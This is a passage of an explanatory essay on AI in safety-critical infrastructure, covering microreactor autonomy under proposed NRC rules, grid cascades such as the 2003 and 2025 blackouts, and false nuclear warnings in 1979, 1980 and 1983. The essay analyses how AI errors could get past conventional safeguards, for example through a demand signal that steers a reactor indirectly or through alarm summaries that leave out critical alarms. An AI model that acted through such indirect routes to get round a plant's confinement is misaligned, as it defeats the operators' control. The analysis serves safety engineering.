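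Such a design limits the harm an AI could cause. A controller cannot switch off the natural circulation of sodium and air, whereas a program with access to a large plant's emergency pumps might be able to stop them. The controller could still damage the reactor by moving the rods badly, but the small amount of fuel and the natural cooling would limit the consequences. Much of the case for autonomy in microreactors therefore depends on the reactor's physics rather than the quality of the AI.

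Power Magazine reports that proposed US rules could let one licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors. Suppose an operator supervises 20 reactors and needs ten minutes to diagnose a fault in each. If a bad software update caused faults in all 20 at once, the last reactor would wait 190 minutes for attention. If every reactor is safe without an operator, the main damage would be lost electricity. But the customers are likely to be places with no other reliable supply, so shutting down all 20 reactors in midwinter could still hurt people.

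These plans remain untested in commercial use. No commercial microreactor was operating anywhere when the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules* reported on the proposed US rules in 2026.

### Can a plant use an unsafe AI safely?

Bye considers a question from another researcher, R. Winther, about whether AI can be used safely even if it is not itself safe. The answer depends on what the plant's safety case relies on. If conventional equipment is enough to prevent an accident whatever the AI does, nobody has to prove that the AI is reliable. However, the AI must then stay confined, with no hidden route to other equipment.

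The protection system is different because the safety case relies on it directly, and Bye does not think this system is ready for AI. Nuclear engineers have been wary of even ordinary digital equipment there. They use different kinds of equipment for the same job, keep analogue back-ups and check the software mathematically. Bye is more willing to accept machine-learning controllers than large language models. Engineers can, to some extent, confirm that a controller gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, but a large language model can invent an answer, so plant operators can never trust it completely.

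In March 2026, *Me, Myself, and AI*, a session at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's annual conference, started from the idea that AI and autonomous technologies "redefine operational boundaries". Bye, who spoke there, disagrees and argues that a plant should first decide what each part of its operation may do, then set requirements according to the risk, and only then ask whether an AI can meet them. To write the conference paper quickly, Bye gave the abstract to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a full draft, but threw away the result, which concluded that AI does redefine the boundaries.

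The weakest point in the argument is the assumption that conventional systems will contain an AI's errors, as Bye partly recognises. AI tools for design and maintenance have no connection to the controls, but they can leave hidden faults in the equipment that the safety case relies on. The assumption is then no longer safe, because the AI has helped to shape the conventional systems.

Bye also wants people in the loop at ordinary power plants, even those with good automatic protection, because designers always make some wrong assumptions. This is reasonable, but operators who mostly watch would lose skill, as Bainbridge described. Bye raises the same worry and suggests, as a "wild idea", that an AI could randomly mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert. In a working plant, the bad advice could cause the kind of errors that operators are meant to catch.

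In its work for Britain's ONR, Adelard similarly reserves full autonomy for uses that do not affect safety or that have hard outer limits. A robot that cleans up a sealed room in a closed plant could qualify, but an AI that ran a large reactor's rods, pumps and valves would not. A naturally cooled microreactor falls between the two. Its physics limits the damage, but its owner would have to show that no sequence of commands can get around that limit.

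### The US regulator's position

The NRC has not written separate safety rules for AI in reactors. In 2023, NRC staff began reviewing the agency's regulations and more than 500 guides. Their October 2024 report found them generally sufficient for AI, with some areas that need clarification. On its website, the agency now calls AI "super intelligence". NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that an executive order of September 2026 required the new name and that it refers to the same systems as before.

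The Southwest Research Institute carried out the analysis behind the review and found possible gaps in 71 guides, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Many of the guides were written on the assumption that a person will perform a test or take an action, and don't address the possibility that an AI might do it. Most of the regulations require only that somebody or something complete the task. They are stricter about some calculations, such as those for emergency core cooling, which must use models based on physics, so a model trained only on data would not qualify.

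The rules are flexible, but the NRC would not necessarily approve an AI controller for a large reactor, because an applicant would still have to show that the plant meets the same safety requirements. The institute also points out in its analysis that an AI needs safeguards that recognise unfamiliar inputs and abnormal outputs, and that there is no widely accepted standard yet for proving that these work.

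The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a proposed rule known as Part 57, would allow remote and autonomous operation of small reactors if the consequences of an accident would be limited. *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, gives the main conditions. A person at the site boundary must receive no more than 1 rem in an accident, about the dose from a CT scan of the abdomen, and the reactor may contain no more than 10 tonnes of nuclear fuel material.

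The proposal then separates plants by how much they depend on people.

| | Operator-dependent plant | Operator-independent plant |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone have to act to keep an accident within the dose limit? | Yes | No |
| Who may operate the controls? | Operators whom the NRC licenses individually | Operators who work under a general licence, after training and exams run by the company |
| Must the NRC's medical requirements for operators be met? | Yes | No |

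Even an operator-independent plant must let its operators shut the reactor down immediately by hand. In an emergency, operators could also depart from the licence conditions if public safety required it. The NRC says it keeps this power in human hands because it cannot predict every situation a plant might face, which is much the same reason Bye gives.

The rule would also permit "load following", in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, such as grid demand. The NRC's current rules for power reactors forbid this. Under the proposal, a plant would need automatic controls, automatic protection or a qualified person who watches continuously and can intervene, so that a demand for more electricity cannot push the reactor into an unsafe state. With load following, an AI program outside the plant could influence the reactor by changing the demand signal,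 without direct access to its controls.

The proposal generally allows more autonomy for reactors whose worst possible accident would be less severe. It does not specify how a company should show that an AI controller stays within the limits. Beveridge & Diamond note that the NRC asked the public whether remote and autonomous operation needs additional safeguards or guidance.

The order behind the proposal set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for a final rule. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC completed its first major change to reactor rules under the same order in late October, but that change concerned the use of government test data in licence applications. A broader rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, has been in force since 29 April 2026. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), an industry group, says the rule also supports operators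 with general licences.

### Emergency response

Once an accident threatens to release radioactive material, protecting the public matters as much as controlling the reactor. In the United States, plant staff recommend protective measures, and state or local officials decide whether to tell people to leave, stay indoors or take iodine tablets. Computer models already help by predicting where the wind will carry a release. An AI could estimate the release, combine measurements, summarise messages or recommend an area to evacuate. People could die if officials followed bad advice from the AI, even though it would not operate any equipment.

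The accident at Three Mile Island, which involved no AI, shows how a correct measurement can mislead people who don't know where it was taken. Two days after the accident began, a helicopter measured 1,200 millirem an hour directly above a vent at the plant. Staff at the NRC's headquarters had just calculated that a certain release would produce the same figure at ground level outside the plant. The measurement reached them without its location, so they took it as confirmation and recommended an evacuation. Officials soon learned of the mistake, but the governor later advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left the area. An AI that summarises hundreds of messages could easily leave out where a measurement was taken.

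Unnecessary evacuations can be deadly. Dozens of patients from hospitals and nursing homes near Fukushima died during or soon after their evacuation in 2011, and Japanese authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to indirect effects of the disaster, including the strain of long displacement. Failing to use good advice also did harm. Officials did not promptly release forecasts from a government computer system, and some residents fled into the path of the radioactive plume.

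An AI that overestimates a release of radiation could prompt an evacuation that kills more people than it saves. Radiation experts commonly assume a fatal cancer risk of about 5 per cent per sievert, although the risk at low doses is uncertain. Suppose 50,000 people live near a plant, and evacuating them would kill 1 in 10,000, or 5 people. An AI predicts that leaving would spare each of them 0.02 sieverts. If the forecast is right, the evacuation would prevent 50,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 50 deaths from cancer. If the AI has overestimated the release by a factor of 20, the evacuation would prevent only 2.5 deaths and still cause 5.

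The opposite error would be worse in this example. If the AI wrongly predicted a tiny dose and everyone stayed, about 50 people would die, whereas evacuation would have killed 5. Officials who are unsure about the forecast would therefore have good reason to evacuate most residents. But if moving hospital patients kills 1 in 50, evacuation helps them only if it spares them more than 400 millisieverts, compared with 2 millisieverts for other residents. An AI that recommended the same action for everyone could cause deaths even if it forecast the radiation perfectly.

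Officials usually have more time to check such advice than a reactor operator has to check a control rod command, though not always much more. They can compare a forecast with measurements on the ground, ask a second team to calculate the dose from different data, and require every figure to include its time, place and unit. These checks work only if they do not depend on the AI's own summary.

The distinction between advice and control can also break down in an emergency. Bye gives the example of expert centres outside the plant, which normally study past events but could begin to advise the control room or change the process directly. An AI that such a centre uses to search old accident reports would normally need little regulation. Once its answers affect which valve an operator opens, Bye would hold it to the same requirements as an advisory system in the control room. A plant has to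 decide beforehand which requirements the AI must meet, because a crew will be tempted to use whatever help is available during an accident.

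## AI in electricity grids

A nuclear plant's protection system shuts down one reactor, which usually leaves the plant safer. Electricity grids also protect their equipment by disconnecting it, but the rest of the grid then has to take over its work. If neighbouring equipment can't handle the change, it disconnects too. A blackout can therefore spread across a region even when most devices work as designed.

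### How a failure spreads

Grids store little electricity, so power stations have to produce it at almost exactly the rate at which customers use it. Engineers monitor this balance through the frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 hertz (cycles a second) in North America and 50 in Europe. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, because the generators slow down, and rises when supply exceeds demand. Large deviations can damage turbines, so protection systems disconnect the generators. If the frequency is already low, each disconnection makes the shortage worse. Automatic load shedding is meant to stop the decline by cutting off blocks of customers before the whole grid collapses.

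Transmission lines can fail in a similar chain. Electricity divides among all the available paths, so operators usually cannot steer it down a chosen line. Suppose three identical lines bring 900 megawatts to a city, 300 on each, and each can safely carry 500. If one line fails, the other two carry 450 megawatts each. If a second fails, the last line has to carry all 900, so it disconnects and the city loses its supply.

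The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains the rule that should prevent this, called the N-1 criterion. Operators must run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single line or generator. After a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to prepare for the next one. In the example, they would have to reduce the flow into the city to 500 megawatts by starting power stations inside it or cutting off customers.

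| Time scale | Typical response |
|---|---|
| Hundredths of a second to a few seconds | Relays, which measure current and voltage, detect a fault and open circuit breakers |
| Seconds | Generators adjust their output, and load shedding starts if the frequency falls too far |
| Seconds to minutes | Central computers adjust power stations to restore the frequency |
| Minutes | Operators start power stations, redirect flows or cut off customers by hand |
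| Hours to days | Crews restart a grid that has collapsed |

The fastest devices act on the least information. Short circuits and severe overloads both produce a high current and a low voltage, so common relays cannot distinguish them. Some relays also act as back-ups for faults well beyond the end of their own line, which makes them more likely to disconnect a healthy line during a cascade. The task force concluded that a cascade "cannot be stopped by human intervention once started", so operators have to act in the minutes or hours before it begins.

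### The 2003 North American blackout

On 14 August 2003, operators had more than an hour to prevent a cascading blackout but did not know they needed to. The trouble began in northern Ohio when a 597-megawatt generating unit on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy disconnected at 13:31, so the utility had to import more power over its lines. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in its control room stopped working.

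This software could sound an alarm or display a message, but it could not operate a line or a power station. Most of the control room's other functions kept working at first, and the operators could still have looked up the state of each line. They had no reason to, because a failed alarm system looked the same as a working one with no alarms to show. Bainbridge had asked in 1983 who would notice when an alarm stopped working, and FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself.

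Over the next two hours, the utility lost four major lines.

| Time | Line | Load as a share of its rating | Why it disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | It touched an overgrown tree |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | It touched an overgrown tree |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% | It touched an overgrown tree |
| 16:05 | Sammis–Star | About 120% | A relay responded to the overload as if it were a short circuit |

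The operators had other chances to notice. A neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator dismissed the report because nothing in the control room confirmed it. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages when the main server failed at 14:41 and its back-up at 14:54. They restarted the main server and believed they had fixed the problem, but did not check with the operators, and the alarms stayed frozen. The regional coordinator should have provided a second view of the grid, but an analyst there had switched off the automatic trigger for a monitoring program while correcting an error, forgotten to switch it back on and gone to lunch.

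According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic system to do this, and its operators did not try. After the fourth line failed, the blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario within about seven minutes. More than 508 generating units disconnected, about 50 million people lost power, and some parts of the United States went without it for four days. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

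Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines and did not routinely calculate the effects of the next failure. Its operators would also have had to cut off load equal to an eighth of the utility's total demand before the blackout began. But without the alarms, they had almost no chance of making that decision in time.

The same servers ran a program that automatically adjusted the output of power stations. It stopped twice that afternoon, for about a quarter of an hour each time, apparently without contributing to the blackout, which was one of the largest in North American history. The program whose loss did help to cause the blackout had no control over the grid. However, if the program that adjusted output had sent a burst of wrong commands instead of stopping, the effect might have been much worse.

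None of this software was AI, but an AI that filters or summarises alarms would have a similar role. Its failure might be even harder to notice than a frozen alarm system, because it could keep producing plausible summaries that leave out a critical alarm.

### The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, a cascade driven by high voltage shut down the grids of Spain and Portugal in less than 90 seconds. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

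Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Transmission lines supply it when they carry little power, so voltage tends to rise at those times.

In the half-hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators stopped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. These standard measures worked, but they also raised the voltage. Operators had meanwhile disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the swings had temporarily lowered the voltage.

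POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that, from 12:32, large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Under Spanish rules, renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. For example, a plant generating 100 megawatts might absorb 20 units of reactive power. If it halved its output, it would absorb only 10, and the 10 units it no longer absorbed would push up the voltage when the grid needed it lower.

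At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, which cut off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost another 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and then 928 megawatts across several regions. Each disconnection also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could neither see nor control, also disconnected. By 12:33:24 the Iberian Peninsula had lost its last connection to France, and more than 50 million people were without power.

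Spain's voltage rules left very little margin before protective equipment could disconnect generators. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, compared with 420 in most of Europe, but some generators only had to stay connected up to 435. Others disconnected even earlier because their owners had set the threshold too low or left out the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

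Load shedding started as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Engineers had built it for a shortage of generation, where cutting off customers brings demand back in line with supply. Here the voltage was too high, and cutting off customers can raise it further because the lines then carry even less power.

ENTSO-E found no single cause of the Iberian blackout, and it does not list AI among the causes. According to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the British energy research centre UKERC, too much renewable energy was not the explanation either. Renewable plants could have helped to control the voltage, but the rules did not require them to. Spain's grid operator had already identified this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

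More autonomy might have reduced the harm. When the voltage began its final rise, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. The rest could have helped, but operators had to decide on and make each connection manually, which took longer than the time left before the grid failed. The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically. An ordinary controller that responds to the voltage could do this, so the case for automation here doesn't depend on AI.

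### How large blackouts get

Most blackouts are small, but very large ones happen far more often than a bell curve would suggest. Researchers call such a distribution heavy-tailed. For large blackouts, it approximately follows a power law:

**Probability that a blackout is larger than x ∝ x^(−α)**

The exponent α determines how quickly blackouts become rarer as their size increases. If α is 1, a blackout ten times as large is ten times as rare, so the two sizes cause the same total harm over time. If α is below 1, the larger blackouts cause more total harm. In general, blackouts in a size class ten times larger cause 10^(1−α) times as much total harm.

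Estimates of the exponent depend on how outage size is measured. The energy and European figures below come from *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023), with 1 subtracted from each to match the exponent in the formula. The figure for power lost in North America comes from *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, and the figure for customers comes from *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (2018).

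| Measure of size | Estimated α | Total harm from blackouts ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Energy not supplied, North America | 0.3 to 1.0 | The same to 5 times as much |
| Energy not supplied, Europe | 0.7 | About twice as much |
| Power lost, North America | 1.0 | The same |
| Power lost, Europe | 1.1 | About 0.8 times as much |
| Customers affected, United States | 1.3 | About half as much |

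Measuring blackouts by the number of customers affected treats an hour without power the same as four days without it, which probably understates the harm of the largest blackouts. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) estimates that large blackouts in the western grid carry more total risk than medium-sized ones.

With such a distribution, an average can be badly misleading. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) notes that the theoretical average is infinite if α is 1 or less, and very hard to estimate from data if α is between 1 and 2. A real grid has a limited number of customers, so its true average is finite, but any estimate of it depends heavily on the largest blackout the analyst considers possible. If α is 0.7, assuming a maximum ten times larger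 roughly doubles the estimate. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) says the largest possible blackout has probably not happened yet.

It is hard to judge from experience whether an AI has made a grid safer, because the largest blackouts are rare. Suppose a grid has 100 small blackouts a year that affect 10,000 people each, and one blackout every 50 years that affects 50 million. Each kind causes an average of 1 million interruptions a year. If an AI halves the number of small blackouts but doubles the frequency of the large one, the average total rises from 2 million to 2.5 million interruptions a year, even though most years have fewer interruptions than before.

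| | Small blackouts | Large blackouts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 1 million a year | 1 million a year | 2 million a year |
| With the AI | 0.5 million a year | 2 million a year | 2.5 million a year |

The AI has raised expected harm by a quarter. But a blackout that happens once every 25 years on average has about a two-thirds chance of not happening in the first ten years. If it doesn't happen, the grid's owners would see half as many blackouts in that decade as before.

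*Logarithmic resilience risk metrics* proposes averaging the logarithm of each blackout's cost. The result is steadier than the average cost because a single enormous blackout has much less influence on it. This is useful for following a trend, but it gives a rise from $1 million to $10 million the same weight as a rise from $1 billion to $10 billion, so a regulator deciding how much to spend on prevention would still need an estimate of the actual losses.

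Researchers disagree about why blackouts follow this pattern. One explanation, self-organised criticality, is that growing demand and pressure to make full use of equipment push a grid towards its limits until a blackout leads its owners to strengthen it. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) instead attributes the pattern to city sizes, which are also heavy-tailed. In the United States, the distributions of blackout sizes and city sizes have similar exponents. A failure that cuts off a city affects everyone who lives there, however the operators run the grid.

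If heavy use of power lines makes large blackouts more common, an AI that helps operators use their lines more fully could do the same without making a mistake. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* provides some support for this. It found that a blackout ten times as large was about 17 times as rare in the months of peak summer use (a power-law exponent of 1.22) and about 55 times as rare in the quieter winter months (1.74). Summer and winter also differ in weather, so the comparison does not prove that heavy use was responsible. If city sizes explain most of the distribution of blackout sizes, an AI could still change how often blackouts start, but would have less influence on that distribution.

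### What AI does in grids

AI's main jobs in grids carry very different amounts of authority.

| Job | What the software does | How an error can reach the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicts demand, wind and sunshine | Operators schedule too few power stations, or the wrong ones |
| Advice | Ranks alarms, diagnoses faults or proposes switching steps | An operator overlooks a problem or carries out a bad step |
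| Automatic switching | Isolates a damaged line and reconnects customers by another route | The new route overloads, or power returns to a damaged line |
| Battery and demand control | Chooses when batteries, heaters or car chargers use or supply power | Many devices change their demand at the same time |

Forecasting is the most established use of AI in electricity grids. A forecast doesn't control any equipment, but a wrong one can lead operators to start too few of the power stations that need hours to start up. Most automatic switching still follows fixed rules that engineers wrote. Batteries often combine AI with fixed rules. A trained model plans when to charge and sell electricity, and a simpler controller responds to changes in grid frequency within a fraction of a second.

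Governments are now paying for AI that is more directly involved in running electricity grids. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up studies of new grid connections.

Most public tests of direct AI control over transmission grids have used simulators. The French grid operator RTE has run a series of competitions, called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which AI agents try to keep a simulated grid working, mainly by changing how lines connect at substations. In the 2020 competition, another program attacked the grid by disconnecting lines. The best agents prevented blackouts in many, but not all, of the scenarios where doing nothing would have caused one.

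On the demand side, some results come from real equipment. In 2018 Google gave an AI direct control of the cooling in several data centres and reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. The AI chose new settings every five minutes, a local control system checked them against safety limits, and staff could take over at any time. Process engineers use similar output limits and fallback controllers. But cooling changes slowly enough to allow such checks, and a bad setting affects only one building, so the savings are weak evidence of how an AI would handle a failing grid.

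As with reactors, tests in a simulator cover only the conditions that the simulator reproduces. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, has analysed many events since 2022 in which data centres and similar sites suddenly disconnected from the grid (NERC, 2026). Current planning studies had not predicted these disconnections. An AI trained or tested on the models used in those studies would have been equally unprepared.

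### Many small controllers acting alike

On 10 July 2024, a piece of equipment failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. The line's protection worked correctly, clearing each fault in less than seven hundredths of a second, but the grid still lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, a presentation for NERC, reports that the loss was spread across about 60 separate connection points. Each lost between 2 and 85 megawatts, so the largest accounted for less than 6 per cent of the total.

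*3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, explains how the data centres disconnected together without a central program directing them. Automatic attempts to reconnect the line caused repeated dips in voltage, six in 82 seconds. Many data centres had equipment that counted these dips and typically switched to back-up power after three within a minute. Most of the lost demand, about 1,260 megawatts, dropped off the grid on the third dip. It stayed off for hours because staff had to reconnect the sites by hand.

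Inside each building, this looked like a success because the computers kept running. Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong. Companies had copied the same designs from site to site, and nobody had coordinated them with how the line reconnects.

A sudden loss of demand leaves a grid with too much generation. When this happened in 2024, the frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took four minutes to settle, and operators had to switch off equipment that was raising the voltage. Nobody lost power. On 22 July 2026, after a line fault in Ashburn, Virginia, more than 3,000 megawatts of data-centre demand, about 3 per cent of the regional total, left the same part of the country's grid. The grid absorbed both losses, so these events show how a sudden drop in demand disturbs a grid, but not how large a drop would cause a blackout.

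The N-1 criterion only partly protects against this kind of failure. Operators prepare for the loss of the largest single line or generator, and losing an 85-megawatt data centre is minor by comparison. Losing sixty of them at once, however, can match the loss of a large power station. If a single controller managed 1,500 megawatts, it would appear in the operators' plans, and engineers could test its settings. Operators can more easily miss the combined effect of many small controllers, because it occurs only when the controllers respond to the same event in the same way.

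These data centres disconnected because their protective equipment followed simple rules. AI did not cause the disconnection, although many data centres run AI. AI could produce the same pattern in batteries, heaters and car chargers if many of them use copies of one model or respond to the same price. Thapa and colleagues note that shared software can create paths for failure that a model of the physical network would not reveal.

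Regulators have begun to deal with data centres. Texas introduced requirements in August 2026 for large sites to stay connected through brief disturbances, and US federal regulators ordered NERC to propose standards for such sites by the end of the year. NERC's draft criteria cover sites with a connected load of at least 20 megawatts. Staying connected exposes a site's own equipment to more of the disturbance.

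A threshold based on the size of each site would not work for household devices, which, like the heaters in the earlier example, matter only in large numbers. If a million car chargers of about 7 kilowatts each start when the price drops at midnight, they add about 7,000 megawatts at once, more than twice the demand that disappeared in July 2026. Britain requires new home chargers to include a random delay of up to ten minutes by default. Spread over that time, the million chargers would add about 700 megawatts a minute, which gives power stations a chance to raise their output to match.

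## AI in nuclear weapons warning and launch decisions

Nobody can undo a nuclear strike, whereas crews can usually restart a power grid within days of a blackout. The computers that warn of an attack cannot launch weapons, but people act on their warnings, and false alarms have sent bomber crews running to their aircraft. Militaries could add AI to this system to generate more warnings or to advise the people who must respond to them.

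### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command and control is the network of sensors, computers, communications and people that a state uses to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. A response to a missile attack has six stages.

| Stage | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects in flight | Separate missiles from sunlight, fires and other noise |
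| Warning | Computers classify the signal and alert command centres | Estimate how many missiles are coming and where they will land |
| Assessment | Officers compare sources and judge whether the attack is real | Combine sensor data with intelligence reports and summarise them |
| Decision | A political leader decides whether and how to respond | Propose options and predict the enemy's reaction |
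| Transmission | Staff confirm that the order is genuine and send it to the forces | Route messages around damaged links |
| Launch | Crews check the order and fire the weapons | Carry out the order without a crew, which most nuclear-armed states have promised not to allow |

The last column lists possible uses because governments reveal little about the real ones. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, which Kimball heads, describes this only as a possibility.

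Nuclear warning and launch systems used automation long before modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which could broadcast launch orders from a rocket if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to approve the launch.

### Why a launch differs from a reactor fault

In a nuclear power plant, a wrong command still has to get past the shutdown system, cooling and containment building. After crews carry out a launch order, almost no barriers remain. A bomber can turn back, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile, and existing missile defences could stop only a small part of a large attack. Safeguards before launch can lower q, the chance that an error takes effect, but nothing comparable to a containment building can lower S after launch.

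Leaders also have very little time to decide. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes much less. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report of a submarine missile off Oregon. William Odom, an aide to the US national security adviser, said the report made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

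A reactor's protection system can shut the plant down whenever it detects a problem, because an unnecessary shutdown usually does little harm. Nuclear warning has no such safe default, because a leader who believes a false alarm may start a nuclear war, and one who dismisses a real attack may lose missiles in their silos. Some states therefore keep the option to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land. Submarines at sea make a quick launch less urgent, since they would probably survive an attack and could retaliate later.

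### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. The plane from which the president could direct a war took off without him. Six minutes into the alarm, satellite data still had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that the radars showed no attack either.

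A technician loaded a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack into a NORAD computer, and the warning system sent the data to much of the command network. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, so officers were sceptical from the start. An AI might have been easier to fool, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack and engineers would have to train a warning model partly on simulations like the one on the tape.

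A faulty 47-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD continuously sent other command centres a message with the number of incoming missiles, even when there were none, to check that the lines worked. When the chip failed, it began inserting the digit 2 into that number. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified documents, which disagree on some details.

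| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | A display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | Its duty controller orders crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 02:31 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | A display at the Pentagon shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
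| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless calls a higher-level threat conference |
| 02:51 | A flying command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally answers that there is no attack |
| 02:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The command centres also received some satellite and radar data directly, which showed nothing. Podvig finds it telling that officers still gave so much weight to a display of random numbers. A Senate report explained the 02:49 conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this explanation far too generous, because NORAD had already rejected the alarm more than once.

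The error returned three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. Bomber crews started their engines again, and Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other centres had ended their conference.

In June 1980, a faulty chip with no authority over any weapon caused two false alarms that led crews in parts of the nuclear force to start their engines. Both alarms were still more than one step from a launch. The crews could switch their engines off, and the president would have joined only at a further level of conference, which nobody had ever called. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the defense secretary later told President Carter to expect more false alerts but trusted "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis.

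### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives his reasons: a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual.

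Petrov deserves credit for a correct judgement under great pressure, but he was not the only safeguard. The computer automatically passed the alarm up the chain of command, where at least three higher levels would have assessed it. Soviet plans at the time also called for retaliation only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. At most, a warning could have led the leadership to issue a preliminary order readying the forces to retaliate. In the popular version, told for example in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Soviet protocol required retaliation and Petrov's decision may have saved the world.

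Petrov did not know how his superiors would react, and he told the BBC that nobody could have corrected any mistake he made. The outcome might also have been worse during a more acute crisis, or in a country that planned to launch on warning.

### What a second sensor adds

In each of these incidents, officers could compare the alarm with sensors that did not share the fault. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. NORAD told Senate investigators that its computers and communication equipment produced false information two or three times a year. Suppose there are 2.5 serious false alarms a year, and the risk of a real attack in quiet times is one in 1,000 years. If the system detects every real attack, the chance that an alarm is real is

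**0.001 / (0.001 + 2.5) ≈ 0.04%**

Suppose an independent sensor wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, while a less independent second source shares the fault behind one in ten. Suppose also that the risk of attack is 100 times higher in a severe crisis.

| Evidence | Chance of a real attack, quiet period | Chance of a real attack, severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.04% | 4% |
| An alarm that an independent sensor confirms | 29% | 98% |
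| An alarm that a less independent source confirms | 0.4% | 28% |

With these invented figures, a leader who did not know that the sources were connected would think an attack almost certain during the crisis, even though the alarm was still more likely to be false than real.

AI could create such connections by combining satellite, radar and intelligence data into one assessment. Podvig imagines replacing the faulty display of 1980 with a screen generated by a sophisticated AI. A call to NORAD might not settle the matter if the people there did not know how the AI had reached its conclusion.

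AI could also make false alarms rarer. If it cut them from 2.5 to 0.25 a year, a single alarm in the crisis would have a 29 per cent chance of being real instead of 4 per cent. That would be an improvement, but officers would have less practice at rejecting false alarms and more reason to believe the next one.

### Kenneth Payne's simulated crises

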